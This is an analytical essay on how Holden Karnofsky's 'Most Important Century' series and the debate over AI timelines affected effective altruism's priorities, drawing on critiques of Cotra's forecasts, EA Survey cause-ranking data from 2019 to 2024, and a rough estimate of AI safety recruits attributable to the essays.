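Karnofsky had invited people to prove him wrong, citing Cunningham's Law, the idea that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He considered that the real experts might have devastating counterarguments but find the hypothesis too silly to answer. He wanted to make it "better-known, more widely accepted, and more influential" so that they would respond.

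As a claim becomes influential, outsiders have more reason to examine it, but people whose careers depend on its believers have more to lose by objecting. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but not that everyone should wait for a mature field of experts before acting. He expected AI to arrive like a slower and more serious version of the COVID-19 pandemic, with every extra year of preparation valuable, and he thought avoiding being late was worth some risk of self-delusion.

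Much of the scrutiny came from people close to the movement. The reviewers of Cotra's report included Jennifer Lin of the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind's safety team and Marius Hobbhahn, who had a grant for independent research on AI safety. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also reviewed it. Open Philanthropy found more of its reviewers for the reports on growth and probability in ordinary university departments, including the philosopher Alan Hájek and the economist Dietrich Vollrath.

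People close to the movement could still be critical. Garfinkel and Trammell both reviewed Open Philanthropy reports, and Becker-Kahn credited conversations with Lin for helping develop much of the critique.

Karnofsky relied most on Cotra's method, which forecasts AI by comparing it with biology, and people argued about that method most. Yudkowsky published a long essay rejecting the whole approach. Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but he thought it greatly overestimated how much computing power a transformative system would need. When he put his own numbers into her spreadsheet, he got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the inputs that match their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

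By the end of 2025, Yudkowsky was making nearly the opposite complaint to Becker-Kahn's. He argued that Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had expected AI too late and thought it too safe, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's risk estimate of about 5% represented the organisation's view, and that his institute should expect funding decisions to follow from them. He said his criticism of Cotra's method had had almost no effect. He also thought it had been predictable that Open Philanthropy's contest would reward arguments for later dates and lower risk, and most of the winning entries did argue against alarm.

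Others disputed his account. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wrote that many staff had expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous than those figures suggest, and had the impression that most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly. They worried that other groups would conclude that AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous. If these recollections are right, Open Philanthropy's published forecasts concealed disagreement inside the organisation.

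Becker-Kahn thought the movement had accepted a claim that was too bold, while Yudkowsky thought its main funder had promoted one that was not bold enough. They cannot both be right about the forecasts, but both could be right that a respected organisation's view carried more weight than the arguments for it deserved.

Elsey and Moss's 2022 *EA Survey*, a poll of about 3,000 people in effective altruism, shows no consensus on longtermism. While 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, 37% disagreed, and answers clustered towards both ends of the scale. Only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, while 43% disagreed. Digital people are central to Karnofsky's picture of the future, though his argument did not require a claim that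 strong.

Neither question was about when transformative AI would arrive. A respondent who rejected longtermism could still have accepted Karnofsky's dates without checking them, so the survey does not rule out a consensus on the forecasts.

Only 23% of respondents agreed that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics instead of embracing contrarian views, while 46% disagreed. Highly engaged people were less likely to agree than others. Some of them may have been thinking for themselves, but others may have preferred the movement's own experts. A commenter on Clarke's first post called this "anti-deference", and gave the example of people in AI safety who dismiss critics such as the psychologists Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker. Newcomers can pick up the habit of ignoring a critic just as they can pick up the habit of trusting a forecaster.

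### What later AI progress can settle

AI advanced so quickly up to late 2026 that it is hard to call Karnofsky's dates recklessly early. Sceptical forecasters did worse on some questions that have already been resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. They expected the record to be still only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's 2020 report had projected a $1 billion training run by 2025.

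People who worried about AI could also underestimate its progress. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano had given this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%.

Forecasters still disagree about AI timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and did not think that deferring to other experts would make that estimate much later.

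These forecasts use different definitions, but even Erdil, Forethought's example of someone with long timelines, has a median well before 2060, the year by which Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance. If Karnofsky's dates were wrong, they now seem more likely to have been too late than too early. In that case, people who trusted them in 2021 may have made the mistake Yudkowsky described and felt less urgency than they should have.

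None of this shows that they had good grounds for their beliefs at the time. A commenter on Clarke's first post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Those people had heard it from other smart people, and the claim eventually led back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but almost none of the people repeating the prediction could explain it.

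If a forecast turns out to be correct, people have good reason to trust the forecaster more next time, but it doesn't show that they had a good reason to believe the forecast in the first place. Knowing the reasons behind a forecast becomes important when the evidence changes. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 within two years. Someone who had only memorised "2050" had to wait for her new number, whereas Kokotajlo could say which of her assumptions he would change and why.

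## What happened to cause rankings between 2020 and 2024

The best record of effective altruists' priorities is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs. It ran full surveys in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, but none in 2021, when Karnofsky published his series. The closest ratings before and after the series are therefore from 2020 and from November and December 2022, more than a year after the last essay.

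Between the 2020 and 2024 surveys, AI risk rose from joint second place to joint first with global poverty. But it had been climbing before the series appeared, and it did not visibly climb faster afterwards.

### How the survey measures priorities

Respondents give "a rough indication" of how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. They choose from five answers, which Rethink Priorities scores from 1 to 5:

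1. The cause should get no resources.
2. It is not a priority but should get some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

Respondents rate each cause separately, and some call several of them the top priority. In 2019, 278 of the 1,687 people who named a top priority named more than one. The rating for AI risk can therefore rise without any other cause's rating falling. A small change in an average rating can also represent many people. If one respondent in ten rates a cause one point higher, its average rises by 0.1.

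The respondents choose to take part, and nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare them with. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* breaks down the 2020 sample of 2,056 people by how they reached the survey. About 23% came through 80,000 Hours, 20% through the Effective Altruism Forum and 15% through local groups. Only 2% came through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to effective charities.

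These groups have different priorities. In the whole 2020 sample, 51% rated a "longtermist" cause highest or tied for highest, a category covering AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other threats to the long-term future. The figure was 57% among people who came from the Forum and 25% among those from Giving What We Can. If 12% of the sample had come from Giving What We Can instead of 2%, the overall figure would have been about 48%. A moderate change in recruitment can therefore move the results by a few points even if nobody changes their mind.

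People who never take the survey are harder to account for. Among respondents who did not want to be contacted about the next survey, 46% gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, compared with 53% of those willing both to be contacted and to take follow-up surveys. If non-respondents are more like the first group, the survey slightly overstates support for longtermist causes.

The label "longtermist" is also imprecise. Rethink Priorities chose it partly because people who rate one of these causes highly tend to rate the others highly too, but it acknowledges that they may do so for reasons other than longtermism.

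### The surveys in order

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, global poverty had the highest average rating, followed by cause prioritisation research, AI risk, climate change and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). About 62% of respondents called global poverty a top or near-top priority, and between 44% and 49% said the same of AI risk.

When respondents had to pick one broad cause, the long-term future moved into first place with 41%, because its supporters no longer had to split their top ratings among AI, biosecurity and other risks. Of those who had called AI risk a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future.

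Switching from global poverty to the long-term future was already common two years before Karnofsky wrote the series. Of the 1,944 respondents who answered a question about changing cause, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from when they joined. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future.

In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Schmiess again found that respondents rated global poverty clearly above every other cause. AI risk and cause prioritisation came next, with nearly identical averages. Biosecurity and climate change were in the group below them, and animal welfare was a little lower. Since 2015, the rating for global poverty had steadily fallen, while those for AI risk and animal welfare had risen. Moss and Schmiess warned that this might be because people who prioritised global poverty had left the movement, not because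 they had changed their minds.

The 2022 *EA Survey* was larger, with about 3,000 people rating each cause. Elsey and Moss reported that global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. They also compared the causes in pairs by counting how often respondents rated one higher than the other, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Each of the three causes won about half the time against the other two, so none had a real lead.

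More and less involved people rated causes very differently, which the averages don't show. Elsey and Moss counted respondents as highly engaged if they described their involvement in effective altruism as "considerable" or "high", and about 55% did. The table gives the percentage of respondents who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, or only to "neartermist" ones, which were mainly global poverty and mental health.

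| Respondents in 2022 | Only longtermist causes | Only neartermist causes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 47% | 13% |
| Less engaged | 26% | 31% |
| All | 38% | 21% |

Another 26% of respondents gave their highest rating to causes of both kinds, and 16% gave it to something else, such as animal welfare. Among highly engaged respondents, AI risk had the highest average rating, and biosecurity also ranked above global poverty.

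Rating causes does not require trade-offs, so Rethink Priorities ran a supplementary survey from December 2023 to January 2024 that asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. About 600 people took part, though not all answered this question. Those who did gave an average of 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farm animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to everything else.

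The ranking depends on how one groups the causes. Global health leads if AI risk is counted separately, but AI and other existential risks together lead with 39.2%. Farm and wild animals together get 23.8%, slightly more than AI risk alone. Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of respondents would give their largest or joint-largest share to global health, compared with 37% for AI risk.

By the 2024 survey, which about 1,850 people answered, AI risk had caught up with global poverty. Both averaged just below 4, the rating for a near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35% of respondents, and global health and poverty for 30%. Animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time, with 21% calling it a top priority. Only 15% said the same of biosecurity, but another 47% called it a near-top priority, so its average was higher than animal welfare's.

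Ballan reported in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that respondents in 2024 gave 36.6% of resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes, and 24.3% to causes that help animals in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term human causes.

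The shares of people who called a cause a top or near-top priority give a rough measure of the change over five years.

| Cause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 44–49% | about 70% |
| Global poverty | 62% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 44–49% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 34–49% | about 55% |
| Climate change | 44–49% | 35% |

AI risk gained at least 21 percentage points, biosecurity at least 13 and global poverty about 8. The 2019 shares may have been lower partly because people that year could also answer that they had not considered a cause or were not sure. Even so, AI risk seems to have caught up with global poverty because more people rated it highly, not because they had turned against global poverty.

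AI risk gained support as a cause after 2022, but agreement that the far future matters most did not grow. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with the survey's statement of longtermism fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. In the 2020 survey, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a statement of longtermism, compared with 46% in 2022, but the 2022 statement was strongly worded, so the two percentages may not measure the same belief.

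### Did AI risk rise faster after the series?

AI risk was already gaining support, so its rating would probably have been higher in 2022 than in 2020 even if Karnofsky had written nothing. If the series had a large effect on the average member, the rating should have risen faster after 2020 than before.

The test compares the change from 2019 to 2020 with the average yearly change from 2020 to 2022. For example, if the average for AI risk had risen by 0.1 in the first period, a steady trend would add another 0.2 by 2022, and only a gain above 0.2 could be evidence that the series had an effect. Biosecurity and nuclear security serve as comparisons because Karnofsky's argument was about AI and gave readers little new reason to worry about pandemics or nuclear war.

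| Cause | Expected after 2020 if the series had a large effect | Change from 2020 to 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Faster rise | Rise continued steadily | Rose |
| Biosecurity | Little change in trend | Sharp upturn | Fell |
| Nuclear security | Little change in trend | Sharp upturn | Fell |

Elsey and Moss described a steady increase in the priority given to AI risk from 2019 to 2022, while biosecurity and nuclear security rose sharply after 2020. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if the essays had had a large effect. Elsey and Moss suggested that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine might have made biological and nuclear risks more visible, or that the movement had begun to promote existential risks as a group.

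The nuclear comparison is less reliable than the one for biosecurity. Ballan wrote that ratings for most causes peaked around 2020 and listed nuclear security among the causes whose ratings had since fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp rise by 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine could help explain high ratings in late 2022, but it came too late to explain a peak in 2020.

The share of respondents who gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, at least jointly, did rise substantially over the period that includes the series, from 51% in 2020 to 64% in 2022. Rethink Priorities used nearly the same list of causes both times. This figure alone is not enough to credit Karnofsky with part of the increase, because the category includes biosecurity and nuclear security, the two causes whose ratings turned upwards. It therefore cannot show that people had become more concerned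 about AI in particular.

Changes in the make-up of the sample probably explain only a little of the rise. Moss told a reader that 44% of respondents were highly engaged in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. If highly engaged and less engaged respondents had each held their 2022 views throughout, the increase from 49% to 55% would have raised the share favouring only longtermist causes by about 1.3 percentage points. Ratings for AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security also rose within both groups.

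The series could have raised the average rating of AI risk by up to about 0.18 points over two years without the test detecting it. This estimate assumes that individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point and that the surveys were random samples of 1,700, 1,600 and 3,000 people. Under those assumptions, chance alone could make the two yearly rates of change differ by about 0.09 points, or 0.18 points over two years. If everyone the series persuaded raised their rating by a full point, an increase of that size would require persuading about 18% of respondents, or about 540 of the 3,000 people in the 2022 survey.

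A few hundred converts would therefore not be detectable in the surveys, even if many of them went on to work in AI safety. The real uncertainty is larger because the samples were not random and the trend before the series is based on a single year. AI risk might also have levelled off in the rankings without the series, in which case a steady rise would hide the series' effect. A survey at the end of 2021, after the essays but before the war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, would have helped.

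The ratings for AI risk and the other existential risks diverged later, between 2022 and 2024, when AI risk's rating rose and those for biosecurity and nuclear security fell. A persuasive argument about AI would produce this pattern, but by then respondents had also spent two years watching AI improve.

### Leaders and organisations

People who ran effective altruist organisations favoured AI before most members did. In 2019, attendees of the Leaders' Forum, an invitation-only meeting, said how they would ideally divide the movement's resources. Elsey and Moss compared their answers with the 2023 supplement and found that members allocated less to AI and other existential risks than the leaders had, and more to global health and farm animals. So more than two years after the series ended, members still favoured AI less than leaders had two years before it began.

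The leaders' answers partly depend on who was invited. A commenter on the *EA Survey* claimed that organisers had historically not invited people who promoted global health, which could make the leadership look more united than it was. The commenter argued that the engagement scale has a similar bias because it defines engagement largely by direct work within the movement, so a committed donor to global health may count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that other measures showed the same pattern. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were more likely than other respondents to favour longtermist causes.

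Members who answered the 2023 supplement wanted the movement to spend a smaller share of its money on global health, and larger shares on AI and farm animals, than it was estimated to have spent in 2019. Leaders had wanted an even larger share for AI.

By 2023, most respondents to the small survey that followed Berger's working group also wanted to shift outreach towards particular causes, but the survey question was about recruitment, not which cause matters most.

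The evidence on ordinary staff conflicts. In Rethink Priorities' data, more than 500 respondents worked for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 did direct work on a cause. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. But a separate survey, conducted at around the same time as the 2023 supplement, covered about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk.

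The word "promising" may explain part of the disagreement. Moss pointed out that people can call every cause promising, and that the word suits a young field better than one that has reached its full size. Someone might think AI safety should get the most money and still see more untapped promise in animal welfare. Questions about how to divide resources are a better guide to priorities, and Rethink Priorities had the larger sample.

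The smaller survey also asked respondents to predict one another's answers, which helps show whether the movement had a false consensus. About 30% agreed that the shift towards longtermist causes had been positive and about 35% disagreed. Only about 25% thought those causes should be the movement's main focus, while 45% did not. Respondents, who work on these causes every week, had expected their colleagues to be much more favourable. Supporters may have been more visible, or sceptics may have kept quiet.

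Some people disliked the change. When Rethink Priorities asked why people were dissatisfied with effective altruism, 16% of those who gave reasons mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. In 2019, differing cause preferences were already the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement. Causes may also affect who joins. In the supplement, almost a third of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about most at the time.

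80,000 Hours had less room to change its ranking because AI was already at the top of its published list of the world's most pressing problems before 2021. AI was still at the top afterwards. In 2019, Rethink Priorities noted considerable overlap between the causes that members rated highest, those that leaders favoured and those that 80,000 Hours recommended. The series gave 80,000 Hours a new way to explain its existing ranking.

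### The turn to AGI in 2025

80,000 Hours changed its priorities more visibly in March 2025, when it announced that its new work would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, though its existing articles on other problems would stay online. AI had previously been first among several problems it prioritised.

80,000 Hours said that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, decades sooner than Karnofsky's forecast, which gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060. His forecast was reason enough to rank AI highly, but the case for reorganising a careers service around AI is much stronger if AGI may be only five years away.

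In October 2025, MacAskill proposed a similar change for the whole movement in the essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He argued that effective altruism should take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. Some people thought instead that the movement had done its work and should fade away, and others wanted it to return to its older causes.

Besides preventing misaligned AI from seizing control, he wanted people to work on what character AI systems should have, whether they can be harmed, what rights they should have, how AI might distort public debate, and how a small group could use it to take power. Karnofsky had already raised some of these questions in the series.

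The members MacAskill was addressing also cared about causes besides AI. In the 2024 survey, even highly engaged respondents wanted to spend more than half of the movement's resources on people and animals in the near term.

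## How much of the change the essays caused

80,000 Hours turned to AGI about three and a half years after Karnofsky finished the series. In between, people in effective altruism read other books about the future, gained and lost a second large funder, and started using ChatGPT. Any of these could have moved them towards AI. Measuring the effect of the series would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if Karnofsky had never written it, which nobody can observe.

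### The ideas and the presentation

The ideas would still have existed without the essays. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that he had "few-to-no claims to originality". In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he called the thesis "not my idea at all" and said he had met it through effective altruists. People who came to worry about AI through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, or through Cotra's draft report, were responding to much the same ideas without any help from Karnofsky.

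Karnofsky contributed the plain language, the order of the argument, the name PASTA, and a long reply to people who found the subject too strange, as he once had. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he chose the title so readers would know he was making a big claim and had to defend it.

To judge how much change the essays caused, one would look for people who already knew the arguments, had dismissed them as too weird, and changed their minds after reading the essays. Nobody seems to have collected such cases.

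Karnofsky's change of mind took years. In 2014 he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to improve the far future. He later attributed more than half of the change to thinking about AI for longer and learning what people could do about the risks, and close to half to progress in deep learning. Readers could get some of that knowledge from his essays in a few hours, but the essays could not replace the years of discussion or the progress in AI.

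### Persuading, supplying a text and signalling

The essays could have influenced priorities by persuading people. They could also have given people who already agreed something good to send to a friend or assign to a class. And because Karnofsky helped run the movement's largest funder, they could have shown people what kind of work was likely to get funding, whether or not the argument convinced them.

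The best evidence of persuasion would be a survey of the same people before and after they read the series, with similar people who never read it for comparison. Without one, the next best evidence comes from asking people what influenced them and seeing whether they mention the essays unprompted. Open Philanthropy did this in 2023 with 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reported how many listed each influence among the four most important to their careers.

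| Influence | People who listed it (of 329) |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 |
| Cold Takes | 5 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 |

The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, which suits the question. Five out of 329 would be consistent with a true share between about 0.7% and 3.5% if the respondents were a random sample, but they were not. Open Philanthropy found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit people. Bergal also warned that respondents may have thought of programmes Open Philanthropy funded because they knew it was running the survey. If anything, that should have led to more mentions of a blog by one of its own leaders.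 However, some respondents had chosen their careers before the series existed. If half of all respondents had, the share among the rest would be about 3%.

The essays do not seem to have brought many outsiders into effective altruism either. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 34 of the more than 3,500 respondents said they first heard of the movement through a blog other than Slate Star Codex, which had its own category. Cold Takes was not among the three blogs they mentioned most. Podcasts were a growing route in, but Sam Harris's show accounted for 63% of the podcast mentions. These figures do not count people who already knew about effective altruism and became worried about AI after reading Karnofsky.

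The series appears in syllabuses, links and reading lists, as we would expect if it mattered mainly as a text to share. When Karnofsky (2021) introduced Cold Takes to the Effective Altruism Forum in *New blog*, he asked the forum's users to share his posts with people who were interested in similar topics but had no background in them.

Career surveys are bad at detecting this kind of influence. A student who read Karnofsky's essay on biological anchors in a university reading group would probably credit the group, so some of the 82 people who named university groups may have read him there. But there were other books to give students. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. Gabriel Wu, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, got a copy of Ord's *The Precipice*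 when he started at Harvard. If Karnofsky hadn't written his essays, organisers would have assigned something else, so the essays made a difference only to the extent that they worked better than the substitute would have.

If the essays changed priorities by signalling what Open Philanthropy would fund, researchers who depended on its money would have changed their topics after the series more than those who didn't. The same argument would also have had less effect coming from someone with no grants to give. Nobody has made either comparison.

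Karnofsky sometimes combined his arguments with the prospect of funding. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, he hoped to explore Open Philanthropy support or prizes for people who worked on his questions, and invited anyone who needed help freeing up four weeks to get in touch. When he left the organisation in 2024, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer had much to do with grants and that confusion about this was a significant problem. He also wanted to get away from philanthropy's "power dynamics". He evidently thought his connection to the money affected how people dealt with him.

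However, anyone looking for funding in 2021 could already tell, before the series began, that Open Philanthropy would pay for work on AI risk. Its list of its staff's key writings on AI starts with a report from 2015. By the time the series began, Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI and $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

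### Other causes, in date order

Several other things happened to the same people at around the same time.

| Date | Event | What it plausibly affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Ord publishes *The Precipice* | Concern about AI, pandemics and nuclear war together |
| February 2022 | FTX's founders launch the Future Fund | Number of grants, jobs and student programmes |
| April to June 2022 | Yudkowsky posts that humanity will probably not survive AI | Urgency and despair among people who already followed the subject |
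| August 2022 | MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future* | Public interest in longtermism |
| Early November 2022 | FTX collapses | Funding, and trust in effective altruism |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive |
| March to May 2023 | Researchers and AI company leaders sign public statements on AI risk | Respectability of the concern, and government interest |

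The effect of *The Precipice* is the hardest of these to separate from that of the series. The book made a similar case to similar readers more than a year earlier, and more than twice as many people in Bergal's table listed Ord's writing as listed Cold Takes. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, credited the book with convincing him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it immediately. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk but also wrote about pandemics and nuclear war. His book therefore fits the rise in all three ratings between 2020 and 2022 better than a series about AI does, though the 2020 ratings probably already reflected some of its effect.

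The Future Fund changed what people could afford to do. Seven people listed it as a top influence, even though they answered after its collapse, when some may have preferred not to mention it. FTX's money also went into AI companies. In 2022, people from FTX and its sister company Alameda Research led a very large investment round in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy was a steadier source of growth. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* called its spending of at least $211 million on growing the longtermist part of the movement "the elephant in the room". That money helped pay for $2.6 million of marketing by 80,000 Hours in 2022 alone.

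Yudkowsky and MacAskill rank high in the table, but Yudkowsky's 2022 posts and MacAskill's 2022 book may deserve little of the credit, because both men had already been influential for years. For example, Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, found the rationalist forum LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Catherine Brewer, who became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, read MacAskill's earlier book *Doing Good Better*.

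The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the biggest obstacle to attributing later changes to the essays. Karnofsky had argued over several essays that AI might soon do much of what people do. After the release, anyone could form an opinion by trying ChatGPT. *Timeline of AI safety* dates an "explosion of AI in the public consciousness" to the release. Within a year, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

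### Outcomes that began too early or too late

Much of effective altruism's shift toward AI was under way before the essays began appearing in July 2021. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a focus area in 2016. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 cause prioritization* shows that support for AI risk had been rising relative to support for global poverty since 2015.

Even some of the changes in 2021, the year the series appeared, had earlier causes. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic all started or grew quickly that year, but Redwood seems to date from 2019, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021. The investor Jaan Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes most of the increase to a pledge he made in 2020 and a sharp rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

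Other outcomes came too late to credit mainly to the essays, because by then people had seen AI improve for themselves. These include the government action of 2023, AI risk drawing level with global poverty in the 2024 survey, and 80,000 Hours' change of direction in 2025. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* found slightly more agreement in 2024 than in 2022 that digital minds will account for most of the future's value. Digital people are a distinctive part of Karnofsky's series, but the change was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and respondents had been using chatbots during those two years.

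The series could have been a leading cause of new changes only for about 17 months, from July 2021 to November 2022. The most promising source of evidence is the people who took AI safety courses or changed careers in that period. The 2022 *EA Survey* is less useful, because it coincided with the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT.

The later growth could still include slow effects of the essays. For example, a student might have first become interested in the subject by reading the series in 2021, then finished a degree and taken a policy job in 2025.

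### What insiders credit

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy, has described this kind of delay. He thought most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, rather than from splashy public communications. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' policies for scaling up AI responsibly, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But he added that writing about AI risk had influenced many of those people years earlier.

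Muehlhauser did not name the writing, and much of it was probably older than the series. He had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. Karnofsky also acknowledged drawing heavily on Muehlhauser's reports, so in this case the influence went from Muehlhauser to the essays. Muehlhauser's team funded behind-the-scenes policy work, so he was well placed to see its results but also had a reason to value it.

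In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without people actively building it. It cites as evidence a survey in which over 60% of respondents named a field-building project as one of their most important influences. This appears to be the survey Bergal reported, so the two accounts should not count as independent support. Both accounts also come from organisations that do or fund field-building.

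Bergal also asked nine people how they came to do work that Bergal considered important. All had started in AI safety within about the previous five years, so there was a fair chance that some would mention the essays. None credited Karnofsky's writing, though Kidd met Karnofsky at a workshop on AI risk in 2022. They mostly talked about friends, student groups, retreats and internships. Adam Kaufman thought he probably owed his job at Redwood Research to a conversation with its chief executive. Bergal chose the nine partly to illustrate the value of such programmes, so their silence about the essays is only weak evidence that the essays had little influence.

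### An illustrative estimate of recruits

A rough calculation can show how much depends on things nobody has measured. The number of people who work on AI safety because of the series is:

readers × share who moved into AI safety partly because of it × share of those who would not have done so anyway

Every input below is an assumption. "Readers" means people who had read at least one full essay by the end of 2023. The last column shows the result when one input varies across its range and the other two stay at their middle values.

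| Assumed input | Low | Middle | High | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 8 to 75 |
| Share who moved into AI safety partly because of the series | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 6 to 90 |
| Share of those who would not have done so anyway | 5% | 15% | 40% | 10 to 80 |

The middle values give 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 30 recruits. The estimate ranges from 0.5 recruits with every input at its lowest value to 600 with every input at its highest.

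The low figure for readers is below 80,000 Hours' 2021 estimate of about 7,400 active effective altruists, while the high figure would require many readers outside the movement. The middle value for the last input is close to the 16% (20 of 123) that the Cambridge alignment course's organisers estimated for their graduates. A few blog posts are probably easier to replace than an eight-week course, which is a reason to take the lower values seriously.

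The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each true value is as likely to be a given factor above the geometric midpoint of its range as below it. Then the result has a median of about 17 and a 90% chance of being between about 2 and 140.

The 2023 survey offers a rough check on these estimates. If about 1,000 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI that year (another assumption), and they resembled the survey's respondents, about 15 of them would have put Cold Takes among their top four influences. That is very hard to reconcile with 600 recruits, who would make up more than half the field. Thirty recruits is possible if some read the essays in a group and credited the group instead, or were still students in 2023. If only 15% of those 15 people would have done something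 else without the essays, then about two people joined the field because of them.

Counting recruits leaves out the effect on people who would have joined the field anyway but joined sooner because of the essays. Brewer guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had led to taking the subject seriously about six months sooner. In the middle case, 170 of the 200 people who moved partly because of the series would have come eventually. If the series brought each of them in six months earlier, that would add 85 years of work, nearly as much as the other 30 would do in three years.
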